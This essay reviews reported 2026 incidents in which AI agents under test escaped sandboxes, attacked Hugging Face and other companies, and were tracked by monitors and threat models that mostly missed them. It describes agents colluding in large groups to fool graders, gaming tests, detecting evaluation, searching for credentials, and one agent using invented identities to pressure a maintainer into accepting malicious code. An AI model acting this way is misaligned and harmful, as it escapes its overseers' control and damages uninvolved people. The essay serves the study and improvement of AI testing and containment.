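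More attempts help, but testers need many to rule out an occasional success. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need to see about 300 attempts without a success. At 100 million tokens an attempt, a single simulation would take 30 billion tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts with that 100-million-token limit. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might succeed where the testers did not.

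A good score on part of a task can also lead people to overestimate a risk. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Still, anyone who had seen only the written plans would have overestimated the danger at the time.

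### Three early warnings

A statement is a prediction only if events can prove it wrong. It should say what will happen, to what sort of system, and by when. The three best-known warnings relevant to the 2026 break-ins all fall short of this in some way.

| Early statement | What happened in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018: an AI slightly above human level will be driven by survival and by rivalry with other AIs | Agents tried to pass their tests, and hundreds of them helped one another |
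| Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018: there is not much risk before an AI leaves its initial confinement | OpenAI's agents found their own way out; Anthropic's were connected to the internet by mistake |
| METR, January 2025: a model can endanger the public before release through theft, misuse by staff, or unintended goals, even during training | Models under test broke into other companies, and OpenAI's agents had misbehaved in training first; thieves and disloyal staff played no part |
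| Apollo Research, April 2025: a scheming AI could corrupt AI research, or a company could build up power undetected | Neither |
| Apollo Research, April 2025: companies will probably use a growing number of systems only internally | OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face |

Turchin and Denkenberger made a prediction about behaviour that is specific enough to check easily, and it looks wrong. They thought the most immediate threat to a runaway AI would be a copy of itself that its owners sent to stop it. When AI systems broke out in July 2026, the copies joined in. Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that they meant an AI more capable than most humans and already improving itself, which the models of 2026 might not have been. If so, the prediction remains open, but it didn't help anyone anticipate the first systems that did break out. They also relied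 on a survey of researchers that gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061, which wouldn't have created much urgency.

Their remark about confinement is harder to judge, because a confined AI can't do much harm almost by definition. They also allowed for exceptions such as bad advice. But they misjudged how an AI would get out. They expected it to trick or pressure its operators into releasing it, whereas OpenAI's agents got out through a server meant for installing software.

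A less famous part of the same paper has held up better. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that an AI without general human intelligence could still be superhuman at finding flaws in software or writing deceptive emails, and complained that other researchers neglected this danger. Although they were thinking mainly of viruses that people would write and release, they were right to suggest that hacking skill might arrive well before an AI capable of taking over the world.

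METR was right about the setting, at a time when most safety policies focused on tests just before release. But it gave no date or probability, so a 2026 without incidents wouldn't have proved it wrong. Its examples of what a misaligned agent might do were sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company and recruiting human supporters, but not attacking an unrelated company to get past a grader. METR deserves credit for a sound warning and advice that would have helped, such as better internal monitoring.

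Apollo Research chose to cover only two scenarios and excluded other kinds of misalignment and misuse. The break-ins fall outside both scenarios, so it would be unfair to count them as a success or a failure. Its expectation that companies would keep a growing number of systems internal is easier to test, but one research model isn't enough to show such a trend, and companies still eventually sell most of their best models.

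Capability tests gave a clearer warning than any of these scenarios. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks on realistic systems. The article appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easy to see which evidence mattered, but the test results came earlier. Epoch AI accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict. People had good reason to think a model was capable of something like this, but much less reason to expect it to happen.

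### What the warnings left out

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began, although she already knew that an attack had taken place. She had assumed that a few agents got out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She hadn't expected 1,200 agents from separate test runs to set up an organisation.

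Earlier writers had considered groups of AIs, but mostly as enemies or competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger's table has a column for interactions between agents, which includes a cold war between two AIs and an attack by an alien AI. Cooperation between copies of a model working on unrelated tasks is less dramatic, but it undermines tests that examine one agent at a time. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they are isolated, about one will escape on average. If any agent that finds a way out tells the others, there is a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1,200) that all of them can escape. A test of a single agent would have put its chance of escape at 0.1%. The 70% figure assumes that the agents search independently, and it would be lower if they tended to try the same things.

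The agents' motive was another surprise. Cotra had thought they wanted answer keys, and hadn't expected some of them to sacrifice their own runs to help the group fool the grader. Such sacrifice is close to the opposite of a drive to survive. IST likewise found that the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all seemed focused on completing a task, or appearing to, rather than on any broader goal.

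Researchers had, however, known for a decade that models cheat on tests. Epoch AI recalls that AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the test's infrastructure and set off a security alert. But nobody seems to have realized that the same behavior could endanger people who had nothing to do with the test if the model were a much better hacker and had many more hours to work.

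The most ordinary problem that early research missed was the misconfiguration that put Anthropic's and Meta's models on the internet. Yampolskiy's categories could include mistakes made before deployment, but such a broad category doesn't tell testers what to check. In all the incidents IST studied, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A checklist of those three conditions would probably have helped the people running the tests more than any of the longer scenarios.

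### Limits of testing before release

Better tests before release might have caught some of this, but testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Models also exploit loopholes in the tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that when a model detects that it is being tested, evaluators have to guess how it would behave in real use.

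Anthropic had a large auditing programme, but it admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder signs. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's processes for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

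A gap like that can survive because a test's features combine in so many ways. If a test has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the task is solvable, whether the internet is open and whether the instructions mention limits, there are 1,024 combinations. A team may check every feature separately without ever running the combination that matters. Anthropic has since added that combination to its tests and says that other gaps probably remain.

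Outside testers have less time and poorer access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often share a single connection with a usage cap. This directly affects the results, because models do better at long tasks when they can use more tokens. With a cap of a million tokens an hour, one full attempt at The Last Ones would take 100 hours, and ten attempts in a row would take about six weeks. A tester with five days could make one attempt and would have to guess how further attempts would turn out.

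Testers can't easily insist on more because companies give them access voluntarily. As Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side". Companies have been a little more generous with investigators after an incident, though investigating after the damage can't replace testing beforehand. The outside team at OpenAI had six days on site, and METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is for an initial eight weeks and can be extended.

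Good tests are also expensive, and testers need new ones because many models now get nearly full marks on the old ones. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that someone had asked the company to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished security flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but would mean running the test on other people's computers.

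Even careful testers face this danger. AISI's report of 4 August 2026 recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, 15 by a Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, as IST recounts it, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It used invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person who had not agreed to be part of a test. The maintainer recognized the attempt and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

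Testers learn more about what a model would do in the world when a test is realistic, but realism also gives the model more opportunity to do it. CSIS thinks that safe tests can't fully reproduce real conditions, and that after recent containment failures, testers shouldn't try to make them do so.

### Turning a finding into a decision

An early finding does little good if nobody has decided how to respond to it. OpenAI staff saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet in May and got an alarm in June, but the tests continued. The company could already have had a rule that if any agent got online from a supposedly sealed run, staff would stop every run using the same server until they knew how the agent had done it. That rule would have applied by 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

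A threshold has to be exact enough that people can't argue it away when it becomes inconvenient. CSIS wants testers to state what harm they are worried about, who might cause it, what that person already has, which obstacle the model removes, and which ones remain. It also wants them to say how much faster or more reliable the model makes the attack, and whether it helps defenders too. For example, a company might decide that a model which finishes The Last Ones in half its attempts may no longer take part in any test with a route to the internet. The newer version of Mythos would have met that threshold. With only ten attempts, luck matters, since a model with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. A careful company should set the threshold below the level it fears, or run more attempts.

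The timing of tests matters as much as the threshold. METR recommended in 2025 that companies test for dangerous abilities no later than just before opening a model to wide internal use, and try to forecast those abilities before training. After the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, went further, writing that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". On this view, outsiders should test models while they are still in training.

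OpenAI's training records support this. A weekly plot of how often its agents probed their surroundings could have shown the rate rising before any single incident looked serious. But a half-trained model can change within days, so a reassuring result soon goes out of date, and testers would need access when companies are most secretive. Chan also doubts that earlier tests and tighter sandboxes solve the underlying problem, which is that it's hard to contain something much smarter than its builders.

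Some people object to this research altogether, arguing that studying imagined disasters takes money and attention from harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent, and unfair decisions by biased software. Focusing on some risks can leave less room for others. The 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It still covers fraud and abusive images, and refers readers to a United Nations panel and others for the topics it dropped.

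The usual reply is that the imagined disasters have started to happen. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and that people often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. This is a fair point, but it's easy to remember only the warnings that came true. Turchin and Denkenberger described several dozen catastrophes, and one partial success from a list that long would be weak evidence of foresight.

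A better reply is that the precautions these threat models call for are often cheap and useful anyway. Isolating test machines, keeping logs that someone reads, and giving one person the authority to stop a run would have limited the damage in July 2026, and they also protect a company against ordinary theft and mistakes. The objection is stronger against expensive measures that would help only in one distant scenario. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma", because if they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. If a threat model specifies something testers could observe within the next few months and what they should do if they see it, people can at least find out early whether the effort was worthwhile.
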